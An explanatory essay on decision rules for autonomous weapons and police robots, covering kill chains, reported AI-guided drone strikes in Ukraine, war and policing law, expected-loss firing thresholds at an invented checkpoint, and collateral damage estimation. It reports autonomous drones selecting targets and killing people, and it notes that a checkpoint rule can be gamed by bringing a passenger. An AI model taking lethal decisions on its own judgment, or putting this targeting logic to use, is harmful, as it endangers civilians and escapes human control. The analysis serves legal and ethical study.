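# Threat-Based and Empathy-Based Decision Rules in Autonomous Weapons and Police Robots

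## How machines come to use force, and which law applies

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A police robot is a ground robot or drone that police use, normally under an officer's remote control. Any use of force by these machines depends on a decision rule, which turns what the system senses into a choice among its possible actions. Under a threat-based rule, the system uses force once the estimated threat passes a set level, and gives little weight to anything else. An empathy-based rule also counts harm to everyone affected and has the system try to infer what the person facing it intends. This rule need not involve feeling, and its name is not a legal term. Whether anyone can build a machine that follows it is still an open question. How much of it the law already requires depends on the setting, because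 soldiers at war and police officers work under different rules about whom they may harm and why.

### From sensor to shot

Militaries call the sequence that ends in an attack the kill chain. Five steps cover what matters for a decision rule.

1. *Detect.* A sensor registers something against the background: heat, movement, a shape, a radar pulse.
2. *Classify.* Software gives the thing a label, such as "tank" or "person".
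3. *Select.* One of the labelled objects becomes the target.
4. *Decide.* A person or a program settles whether to use force against that target now.
5. *Engage.* The weapon fires, or flies into the target and explodes.

A machine can classify a target simply by comparing sensor readings with a stored target profile, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). Newer systems use machine learning instead. Developers train a model on thousands of images until it recognises a category, but the model derives its own rules from patterns in those images, so no one can fully predict what it will do (Kramer, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026). The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the system compares camera pictures with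 examples and steers towards a match, but does not understand the situation as an operator does.

Selecting a target also involves ranking the candidates. In January 2026, on a Swedish test range, a small drone with onboard AI found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* also reports that people had set the mission's limits and kept a pilot on standby, who did not have to intervene.

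A more complex decision rule would have to operate at the fourth step, but the simplest autonomous weapons attack any object that matches the category. They do not estimate how much of a threat the object poses. If people considered danger, harm or alternatives, they did so earlier, when they chose the category and the area.

### Where a person can sit

A person can enter this sequence at different points. With a "human in the loop", an operator chooses each target and orders each strike. With a "human on the loop", the machine carries out all five steps while a supervisor watches and can veto its actions. With a human "out of the loop", someone activates the weapon and nobody intervenes afterwards. Outlook India cautions that these are not agreed legal categories, and US military policy has its own three-level version.

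The same hardware could fall into any of the three classes, depending on what its owners allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

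A veto is less useful the less time an operator has to use it, and an attacker can send drones faster than an operator can assess them. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*, Ukraine counters Russian Shahed attack drones with an interceptor that completes the attack automatically after a person has selected the target and authorised the engagement.

Even what counts as "choosing the target" can be unclear. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered into cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that the commander selected those tanks in any useful sense, because he approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

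Three families of system follow from where the person sits, and all three are in service.

**Remote control.** The most common example is Ukraine's small first-person-view drones, which pilots fly through a video link. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of these drones and armed ground vehicles, and no infantry. People steered every machine remotely, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

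In **decision support**, software proposes targets and a person approves them, often long before anyone launches a weapon. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that Israel uses the best-known examples, Lavender and The Gospel, to generate and rank targets. The Israel Defense Forces reject that description and call Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

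**Autonomous weapons.** Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar emitters whose positions were unknown at launch and dives into them. Automatic guns that defend ships at close range are another old example. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites these guns as evidence that autonomy can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour.

Autonomous attack is about thirty years old, and the argument today is mostly about weapons that target people. In August 2026, the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC jointly called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans, as distinct from missiles or infrastructure, and on those whose effects an operator cannot predict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* (2026). Human involvement does not guarantee mercy, either. Conroy argues that some of the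 most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars was planned and carried out by people overseeing software that did exactly what they asked.

In all the widely known armed uses of police robots, an operator controlled the robot remotely. In Dallas in 2016, for example, officers killed a gunman with an explosive charge carried by a robot they had steered towards him. There is no comparably well-known case of a police machine selecting a person and using force without an operator, though the public record may lag behind practice.

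### Drones that finish the attack alone

Jamming has pushed both armies in Ukraine towards autonomy. A radio-controlled drone often loses its signal in the last seconds before impact, so engineers added a function called target lock. The operator marks a target on the video feed, then software tracks it and keeps the drone on course if the link drops. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes the procedure in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense defined above, because a person picks the target.

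Both sides routinely use this technique. Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, according to Hindustan Times. CSIS interviews, with data to the end of 2024, indicate that about 10 to 20 percent of strikes succeeded under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law claims a smaller gain, a factor of two to five, for its add-on module, which is priced from $150. Both figures come from people with a stake in the technology, but both indicate that it makes strikes more likely to succeed.

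Figures for more autonomous weapons are harder to interpret. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military reference works, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months and that most of those strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. This does not establish that thousands of attacks were autonomous, because "AI targeting" can mean either that software found the target or that it held on to one a pilot had marked. El HuffPost lists the Hornet among the drones with target lock, and Zhluktenko maintains that every system now deployed keeps a person involved in choosing the target.

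The strongest public evidence that a weapon has selected its own target in combat and killed people comes from a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators sent about six small Molniya drones towards a petrol station. One missed, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone's software had picked the exact aim point, most likely propane tanks, during the approach. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasons: the drones had cameras but no antennas, none transmitted radio signals, and each carried a cheap Nvidia minicomputer. The missing antennas alone would prove little, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs none. The code is stronger evidence, and specialists could read it because the minicomputer had no encryption. They found both terrain pictures for navigation and the kinds of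 object that the drone had been trained to attack.

The account comes from only one side in the war. The wreckage that reporters saw came from two other drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed only that the modules in the photographs were its product. Propane tanks were probably a target, but this has not been proven. Still, target categories in a drone's code are hard to explain unless its makers meant it to look for them.

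Similarly, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has acknowledged strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that selects targets without any radio connection to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports the acknowledgement and his statement that the drone was not in mass production. The targets were fuel depots and military equipment, and by his account the tests killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*. An admission by the responsible minister is good evidence, especially because it is hard to reconcile with his own ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

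Much less evidence supports the claim that autonomous drones have deliberately hunted people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone entrepreneur, told New Scientist in 2026 that two years earlier ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" had searched a stretch of front near Chasiv Yar and attacked whatever they found. Piloted drones later found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but was not present, no video exists, and nobody can check the story independently, as Watson's *Ukraine* points out. Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Two other cases are just as uncertain. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone selects its own targets, and a 2021 UN report raised the possibility that the Turkish Kargu-2 may have done so in Libya, which the manufacturer disputes.

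Some of the disagreement is over what counts as an autonomous weapon. One specialist told UNN in 2026 that talk of fully autonomous weapons was premature, since an operator would still guide the drone to an area before it searched for and identified the target by itself. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that then attacks what it finds is an autonomous weapon. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone has target lock or selects its own target, since the two types, according to Hindustan Times, may share an airframe, camera and computer and differ only in software.

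### Status and conduct

Two bodies of law govern force by the state, and they start from different facts about the person on the receiving end.

Under international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, whether someone may be attacked in an armed conflict depends first on status. A soldier in the enemy's army is a lawful target because he belongs to it. The other side may attack him while he eats, sleeps or retreats, and need not show that he was about to hurt anyone. It may not attack him once he surrenders, or once capture or wounds take him out of the fight, and it may never target medics or chaplains on this basis. For civilians, conduct matters too. They are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The rule is less settled for fighters in armed groups without uniforms. ICRC guidance from 2009 treats them as targets if they have a continuous combat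 function in the group, while some governments think any membership in its armed wing is enough.

Even when the target is lawful, attackers must take feasible precautions and must refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. All these rules already bind the users of autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with such weapons. The Turkish outlet A News reports that a conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended with plans for two more years of expert talks.

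Policing is governed by human rights treaties and national law, which don't allow anyone to be targeted for their status alone. Police who find a murderer asleep must arrest him, whereas soldiers may bomb an enemy barracks at night. An officer may use force only in response to what a person is doing or is about to do, only if nothing less harmful would work, and only if the harm, including harm to the suspect, is in proportion to the danger. The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms allow police to use lethal force intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life.

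In war, classifying a target correctly can occasionally settle most of the legal question, as with an enemy air-defence radar in an empty desert, but usually it does not. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage, and a program that recognises propane tanks has no information about either condition. In policing, no label is enough. "Man with a gun" could describe an attacker, a shopkeeper defending himself or an officer out of uniform, and whether force is lawful depends on what he is about to do.

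### Which law applies where

The applicable law depends on the facts of the situation, not on whether soldiers or police use the force. An armed conflict between states exists when one uses armed force against another. For an armed conflict to exist between a state and an armed group, the violence must reach a certain intensity and the group must be organised. Below that threshold, policing rules apply even if the government sends its army. Human rights law also applies during war. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life still applies in hostilities, but that the law of war determines which killings count as arbitrary.

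Occupation involves both policing and hostilities. An occupying army must maintain public order and safety, so in daily dealings with inhabitants (patrols, protests, theft) its soldiers act as police, and any force they use must respond to a person's conduct. When they fight organised armed groups or the enemy's troops, they may follow the rules for hostilities.

Border control is policing. Crossing a border without permission does not threaten anyone's life, so a sentry gun that fired at anyone who entered a strip of land would fail the policing test for lethal force. The law of war applies only where the border is also a front line, and even there it permits attacks on fighters but not on migrants.

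Calling an operation counter-terrorism does not determine which law applies to it. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who they believed were about to set off a bomb. The three had no detonator with them. The European Court of Human Rights judged the case by policing standards and found in 1995 that Britain had violated the right to life. It accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them, and found fault largely with the planning, which had made too little allowance for the chance that the intelligence was wrong. The law is less settled when a state attacks suspected terrorists abroad. The United States has claimed since 2001 to be in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda that is not confined to one battlefield. Many lawyers reject this claim and hold that a strike far from any fighting must meet the much stricter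 policing standards.

Both sets of rules can apply within the same minute. A car speeding towards an army checkpoint in occupied territory may carry a fighter with a bomb or a family whose brakes have failed. The soldiers usually have only a few seconds of evidence from which to work out who is in the car and which law governs their response.

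## Threat-based and empathy-based rules: what the difference is

A system with a threat-based rule estimates the threat from its sensor readings and uses force if the estimate exceeds a threshold that people set beforehand. The estimate can be a probability, a score or a short list of yes-or-no conditions.

For each available action, a system with an empathy-based rule estimates the harm to each person affected, including the person it might shoot. It multiplies each harm by its probability and by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the action with the lowest total. The probabilities depend on what the person in front of it intends, so the system has to infer that too.

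A threat-based rule needs little information, as air-defence software shows. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) describes a program that ranks incoming aircraft by proximity, capability and "intent". An aircraft gets a higher intent score if it is heading for a defended site and will reach it sooner. A bomber on an attack run and a lost airliner on the same course at the same speed would therefore get the same intent score, even though their pilots want different things. A companion design, *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009), matches weapons to targets by kill probability and lethality.

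### Three meanings of empathy

People use the word "empathy" for three different things.

- **Feeling with another person.** Someone else's fear or pain produces a similar state in the observer. *Dissecting empathy* calls this affective resonance.
- **Inferring another person's state of mind.** The observer works out what someone knows, wants or is about to do. *Dissecting empathy* defines this ability as one that needs no emotional response.
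- **Giving another person's harm a weight.** The harm counts against an action when the observer decides what to do. In people this usually comes with an emotion, and *The Nature of Empathy* distinguishes such concern for the other from the observer's own distress.

A person can have trouble feeling for others without having trouble inferring their thoughts, or the reverse. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less empathy for victims of aggression than the comparison group, but were not significantly worse at working out what others were thinking. Autistic boys had trouble working out other people's thoughts, but cared about victims as much as the comparison group did. The groups had only 21 to 31 boys each, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that boys with psychopathic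 tendencies were as good as the comparison group at inferring thoughts. Still, the opposite profiles of the two groups are hard to explain if feeling and inferring are a single capacity.

A program can give harm a weight without feeling anything, since the weight is just a number. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) trained software agents in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares where agents collect tools and build things. They multiplied the agent's own reward by one "caring coefficient" and the expected future success of the others by another. The agent ignored its effect on the others when the second coefficient was zero, and ignored its own reward when the first was zero.

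In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had an agent estimate the value of another's situation by imagining itself in that position, by its own standards. This method would work poorly in a weapon, because a robot that loses little when a bullet hits it would estimate that bullets do little harm to people. Bussmann and colleagues assume that some outcomes, such as physical harm, are bad for all agents, but the designers of an armed robot would have to specify how bad such harm is for humans.

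An empathy-based rule needs both inference about people and weights on their lives. A sniper who predicts exactly when his victim will leave cover is good at inference but gives the victim's life no weight. A machine that gives everyone's life a high weight but cannot tell an attacker from a lost driver will hold fire at the wrong moments. Whether a decision to kill also requires compassion is a separate question. Many critics of autonomous weapons think it does, but Heller (2023) disagrees.

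### When firing beats holding

Consider a machine that can only fire or hold. Let p be the probability that the person approaching is an attacker, M the harm from a missed attack, and F the harm from a wrongful killing. Assume for now that correct decisions do no harm and that shots always work.

If the machine holds, it incurs M whenever the person is an attacker, so its expected loss is pM. If it fires, it incurs F whenever the person is innocent, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Firing is better when

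(1 − p)F < pM

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

This is a standard result. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle that a classifier should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) uses this principle to derive the same threshold, which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of both error costs. *The threshold model revisited* describes a medical version, Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value.

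The formula can also be used to calculate, from a given threshold, how bad a wrongful killing is assumed to be relative to a missed attack. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrongful killing is nine times as bad. Designers who claim that their machine's decisions depend only on the threat have therefore still given a weight to innocent life, perhaps without noticing.

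### A checkpoint with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, cars approach an army checkpoint, and 1% of the drivers intend to ram it. A detector raises an alarm for 95% of attackers and 5% of other drivers.

Out of 10,000 drivers, 100 are attackers, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent drivers. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so after an alarm, the probability p that the driver is an attacker is 95/590, or about 0.16. This is much lower than the detector's 95% accuracy because p also depends on the base rate, the share of attackers among everyone who approaches, which here is 1%. A detector that was right 99% of the time for both groups would only bring p to 0.5.

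Suppose a missed attack would kill several soldiers, so that M = 10 and F = 1. The threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The probability that an alarm is a real attack is higher, at 0.16, so the machine fires at every alarm and kills 95 attackers and 495 innocent people. Under these weights this is the right choice, because the innocent deaths count as a harm of 495, while missing the 95 attacks would have counted as 950.

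It would be very hard to defend in law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and 84% is a lot of doubt. Police rules forbid the shooting if anything less harmful would work. So a designer can't get a lawful threshold from the formula, whatever costs go into it.

If an unmanned robot replaces the soldiers and nobody else is in danger, the only loss from a missed attack is some equipment, say M = 0.05. The threshold rises to 0.95 and the machine holds fire, although the driver, the alarm and p are unchanged. A machine with a threshold fixed for the staffed checkpoint would still shoot.

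This is one reason to expect more restraint from remote systems. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, relays the argument that remote operators can take in more information, judge better and use less-than-lethal force. It raises the argument in connection with the Dallas police robot, but M was not small in that case because the gunman also threatened officers and the wider community. A robot lowers M only if it replaces the people in danger.

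Suppose the soldiers are present again, with M = 10, and the machine can give a warning as well as hold fire or shoot. The warning does innocent drivers no harm, and it reduces the loss from a missed attack from 10 to 1 because the soldiers have time to take cover. The expected losses after an alarm are then 1.6 for holding fire, 0.84 for shooting and 0.16 for warning.

A much less effective warning would still be better than firing, as long as it reduced the harm from a missed attack to below about 5.2. Preventing half the harm would be enough. With the original figures, the option to warn raises the threshold for firing from 0.09 to 0.5, because the alternative to firing is now warning instead of doing nothing.

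Other fields have similar third options. A doctor can rule out a disease, investigate further or treat, as *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers programs that can leave a case unclassified when their confidence is too low.

### What real checkpoints add

Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel (2014), in *Tying up loose ends*, studied 1,060 recorded incidents in which vehicles approached NATO positions in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009. Soldiers relied almost entirely on whether a vehicle slowed down or stopped when they signalled, and escalated until it did or until they destroyed it. The incidents included 204 civilian casualties and 7 suicide attacks, and the soldiers repelled none of the attacks.

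Seven in 1,060 is about 0.7%, which looks close to the invented 1%. But soldiers wrote reports only when they had escalated to at least a signal flare or dazzling laser, so the share of attackers among all approaching vehicles was probably much lower. With the invented detector and M = 10, the formula switches from holding fire to firing when the base rate rises above about 0.5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, p after an alarm would be only 0.02, and the machine should hold fire. Designers would need to know the base rate to within a factor of two, in a war where it changes from month to month.

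Warnings also provide information. In the Afghan reports, drivers complied after 89% of warning shots and carried on unhurt after 8%. The remaining 3% killed or injured someone. If attackers never comply, as Keller and colleagues assume, these rates raise p at the invented checkpoint from 0.16 to about 0.7 for a driver who keeps coming after the shot. That is much better evidence than the first alarm, but about three in ten of these drivers would still be innocent, and some of them may not have understood the signal.

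The same reports undermine the assumption that shots always work, because when soldiers shot to kill, they killed or injured someone in only 72% of cases. If that rate applies to both attackers and innocent drivers, and injuries count as deaths, the expected loss from firing in the invented checkpoint example rises from 0.84 to about 1.05. That is still lower than the expected loss from holding fire, but the difference is smaller.

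Human soldiers at these checkpoints often followed something close to a threat-based rule. The rules of engagement allowed them to use deadly force against anyone who posed an imminent threat, including anyone who showed "hostile intent". *Dangerous feelings* (Gregory, 2019) reviews 154 declassified reports on checkpoint shootings. Investigators found that soldiers had followed the rules in 119 cases and broken them in only five. One of the people shot was holding a potato that the soldiers took for a grenade. General Stanley McChrystal, then the commander in Afghanistan, said that none of the many people his forces had shot had proved to be a real threat. Most of these shootings were therefore errors that the rule allowed. The paper also argues that soldiers judged intent largely by feeling, and that assumptions about race and gender shaped those feelings. It says soldiers often presumed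 that men of military age were hostile, so having feelings did not make their estimates of p more accurate.

### The attacker's own life

So far, killing a real attacker has cost nothing. Let A be the weight of his death. Firing now has an expected loss of (1 − p)F + pA, and the threshold becomes

p > F / (F + M − A)

as long as M is greater than A. If A is at least as large as M, the machine should never fire.

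Suppose the attacker's life counts as much as an innocent person's, so that A = 1. With soldiers at risk (M = 10), the new term raises the threshold only from 0.09 to 0.10. With only a robot at risk (M = 0.05), a machine whose rule lacked the term would kill an attacker to save the robot once p passed 0.95. Adding the term prevents the killing even when the attack is certain, because a human life outweighs the equipment.

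The law treats A differently in policing and in war. Police must count harm to the suspect when they judge whether force is proportionate, so A is always above zero. In war, proportionality concerns harm to civilians, so A is zero for an enemy fighter who is a lawful target. Once he surrenders or is otherwise out of the fight, no value of M makes it lawful to attack him.

An empathy-based rule gives weight to everyone's harm, so it goes beyond what the law of war requires on this point. A designer could match the legal requirement by weighting harm differently for different people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a version of their method with a separate caring coefficient for each agent. Another variant penalises an agent for leaving others worse off than they started but gives it no credit for helping them, which is closer to a duty not to harm than to general goodwill.

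At a checkpoint in occupied territory, either set of rules may apply, so the machine would have to determine the driver's status before it could set A.

### Different in kind, or only in the terms?

Mathematically, a threat-based rule is a special case of an empathy-based one. If a designer removes every action except firing and holding, sets A to zero and fixes M and F in advance, the rule reduces to "fire when p exceeds a constant". The designer can also add terms and actions one at a time until the rule takes everyone into account, and there is no sharp point at which it changes from one type to the other.

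Two different rules can produce the same behaviour, which makes testing harder. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent's task reward was only for reaching a goal quickly. It could smash vats, some of which had a person trapped inside. The researchers added a term that penalised damage and an empathy term that used the agent's own experience of being stuck in a vat to estimate the trapped person's situation.

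In a layout where the occupied vat stood on the shortest route, an agent with neither extra term still rescued the person 98.7% of the time, because the vat was in its way. In a layout where a rescue required a detour, that agent never rescued the person. The agent with both terms rescued the person in 99.8% of runs in the second layout, and removing only the empathy term reduced that to zero. Anyone who had seen only the first layout would have thought the plain agent cared about others. A useful test of an armed machine has to include situations where the two rules recommend different actions, such as the robot-only checkpoint.

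Tong and colleagues also show that a program can estimate another's situation and act on it even when this hinders its own task. But the person in the vat never moves and has no reason to deceive anyone, so the gridworld has nothing like the problem of an attacker at a checkpoint who tries to look like an ordinary driver.

The engineering difference between the two rules is therefore much larger than the difference between their formulas. A threat-based rule needs one estimate and one comparison, while an empathy-based rule needs a working model of the people involved that covers whether the driver has seen and understood the signal, who else is in the car, and how each person would react to a shout or a shot. Adding A to the formula takes one line of code, but reliably modeling a frightened stranger is an unsolved research problem, and it is the main reason to doubt that anyone can build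 such a machine.

Both rules can fairly be criticized because, in a weighted sum, a large enough M can justify anything. At M = 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.0001, and the invented machine would fire at every driver, because even a driver who sets off no alarm has a p of about 0.0005. The law contains prohibitions that no weight can override, so a lawful machine would need some fixed constraints in its code as well as weights.

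### The case for a simple threat rule

Simple rules are fast, which matters for the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships at close range and has seconds to stop a missile. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists the gun's criteria as whether an object is getting closer to the ship, can manoeuvre to hit it, and is travelling between a set minimum and maximum speed. Devitt considers this safe because only weapons could meet the criteria, but a fast aircraft flying straight at the ship might also meet them, and crews have to keep friendly aircraft out of the way.

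There is nobody inside a missile, so A is zero and F is close to zero, while M may be an entire crew. The formula therefore gives a threshold of almost zero, which is why the gun needs so little evidence and should fire at nearly anything that fits its criteria. A warning would be pointless and there is no state of mind to infer, so an empathy-based rule would give the same answer more slowly.

Threat-based rules are also easier to predict and test. A rule with three yes-or-no conditions has only eight combinations, so engineers can check them all. They still have to test whether the sensors detect each condition correctly. No one can list every situation in which a model of human intentions might be used. Devitt points out that an error in an autonomous weapon could repeat across hundreds or thousands of copies, and expects people to demand far greater competence from such machines than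 from a human in the same conditions.

Simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones when data are scarce. Keller and colleagues report a comparison of short decision trees, which check one clue at a time, with two more complex statistical methods on 11 medical problems. The complex methods fitted the full data better, but when the methods learned from only 15% of the data and had to predict the rest, the short trees did better because they had picked up less noise. War rarely provides large, clean datasets. Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020), in *Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making*, found that a rule with three clues could predict about 80% of British Army experts' infantry decisions. This suggests that experts' choices are simpler than they look, but it doesn't show that the choices were right.

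A short rule is also easier to justify afterwards. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports that people hold robots and humans to the same norms for life-and-death decisions but judge their decisions differently. People excuse a human partly by imagining what the situation was like for that person, which they cannot do for a robot. A robot would have to state its reasons, and a short rule gives it one that others can check, such as "the object was approaching at missile speed."

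These advantages also apply to other tasks where the target is an unmanned weapon in flight with nobody underneath, such as stopping rockets, shells or attack drones over open water. Over a city, falling debris can kill people, so F is no longer close to zero.

They carry over much less well to decisions about people. Keller and colleagues designed a short tree for checkpoints with three clues: whether the driver is alone, whether the car is approaching fast, and whether there is any other sign of threat. In simulation, the best versions killed or injured about 80% of attackers and 2% of civilians. But the probabilities behind those figures came from interviews with five German instructors who had never served in Afghanistan. Their combined guesses imply that about 2% of all approaching vehicles were suicide attackers, three times the share among the recorded escalations. The tree also rates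 a car with a passenger as much safer, because no such car had been involved in a suicide attack up to that point. An attacker who learned this could get the safer rating by bringing a passenger.

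## Proportionality in war and whether it can be computed

An attack on a lawful target may still be unlawful, because a bomb that destroys a tank may also kill people in a nearby house. The rule of proportionality bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule appears in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions (full text in the Legal Tools online library). The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, treat the rule as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

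### What the words mean

**Expected civilian harm** is a forecast of deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects such as houses. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. Only the five expected deaths are weighed against the military advantage, so the other ten do not make the attack unlawful. An attacker who expects fifty civilian deaths for a trivial gain breaks the proportionality rule even if nobody is killed.

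The treaty does not specify how to handle uncertain forecasts. A strike that will certainly kill five civilians has the same expected death toll as a strike with a 1% chance of killing 500, and anyone who programs the rule has to choose whether to treat them alike. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt also applies to forecasts of civilian deaths.

"Excessive" has no accepted definition. It does not simply mean "greater", and Schmitt and Thurnher reject comparing the number of dead civilians with the number of enemy fighters put out of action. The law allows more civilian harm as the anticipated advantage grows, but it does not specify how much harm a given advantage justifies.

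**Concrete and direct military advantage anticipated** is the benefit the attack is expected to bring to the military operation. It has to be substantial and fairly close in time, so a hope that bombing will wear down enemy morale over the next year does not count. Lawyers disagree about whether the safety of the attacker's own troops counts as part of this advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher take the more common view that it does not, and matters only when deciding which precautions are feasible.

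The proportionality rule counts only civilian harm, so the death of a soldier who is a lawful target never weighs against an attack and can even count as part of the military advantage. If a family lives next to a barracks, bombing the barracks is easier to justify when 200 soldiers are sleeping there than when two are. Other rules protect fighters, but to "a much more limited extent" than civilians, according to the ICRC.

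Wounded fighters are a harder case. Suppose that two of the three fighters in a building are unconscious and the third keeps firing a machine gun. Nobody may target the unconscious men, but an air strike on the gunner would kill them too. The treaty's proportionality rule mentions only civilian losses, and lawyers disagree about whether the two deaths count under it.

### The reasonable commander

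The treaty does not specify who judges what is excessive. Courts and military lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment".

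Two competent commanders can therefore disagree about the same target without either breaking the law. This is a problem for a programmer. An image classifier learns from correctly labeled pictures, but nobody has a large collection of attacks with agreed verdicts on proportionality.

### Precautions

An attack can be unlawful even if the expected harm is not excessive. An ICRC report on a meeting of experts explains that incidental civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker also took all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it. Under Article 57, an attacker must:

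- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive;
- give civilians effective advance warning, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- when several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least.

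"Feasible" means practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt and Thurnher apply this to autonomous weapons. If an army can spare a scout drone that could narrow down the enemy's position before the weapon enters the area, it must use the drone. If cutting power lines would disrupt enemy command just as well as bombing a substation, with less danger to civilians, the army must cut the lines.

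They also draw the stricter conclusion that an army may not use an autonomous weapon if a system under human control would cause less civilian harm, be just as likely to succeed and pose no significant risk to its operator. The same comparison can favour the autonomous weapon, for instance if its sensors are better at telling people apart.

Some of these duties are easier to compute than proportionality because the military gain stays constant. Devitt imagines an autonomous weapon that compares the civilian harm from hitting one corner of a building or another, faster than a person could. If either strike would destroy the target, the weapon only has to estimate the civilian harm from each and pick the lower figure, without having to estimate the target's military value.

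The duty to cancel an attack is harder to apply, because somebody must first notice the problem. Devitt also considers a child who walks into a targeted building after launch. A weapon that could detect the child and turn away would prevent a death that a shell could not. But if the weapon has no link to its operator and its software does not recognise the child, nobody can cancel the attack.

### How planners estimate civilian harm

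Armed forces have turned part of the proportionality rule into a routine called collateral damage estimation. A detailed public version is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US military instruction. Its method has five levels of analysis, which fit into five practical steps. Defense Daily reports that American commands have since moved to a classified edition. A Joint Chiefs course syllabus from August 2026 still lists a casualty worksheet and tables of weapon radii as training materials.

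1. *Identify the target.* Analysts check that someone has positively identified the target and that it is a valid military objective. If either confirmation is missing, the process stops.
2. *List what is nearby.* Analysts draw a boundary around the target at a distance that allows for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. They record every structure inside it unless the structure is clearly uninhabitable, and they count people whom the enemy is using as involuntary shields. If they have no pictures less than 90 days old, they must tell the commander about the added risk.
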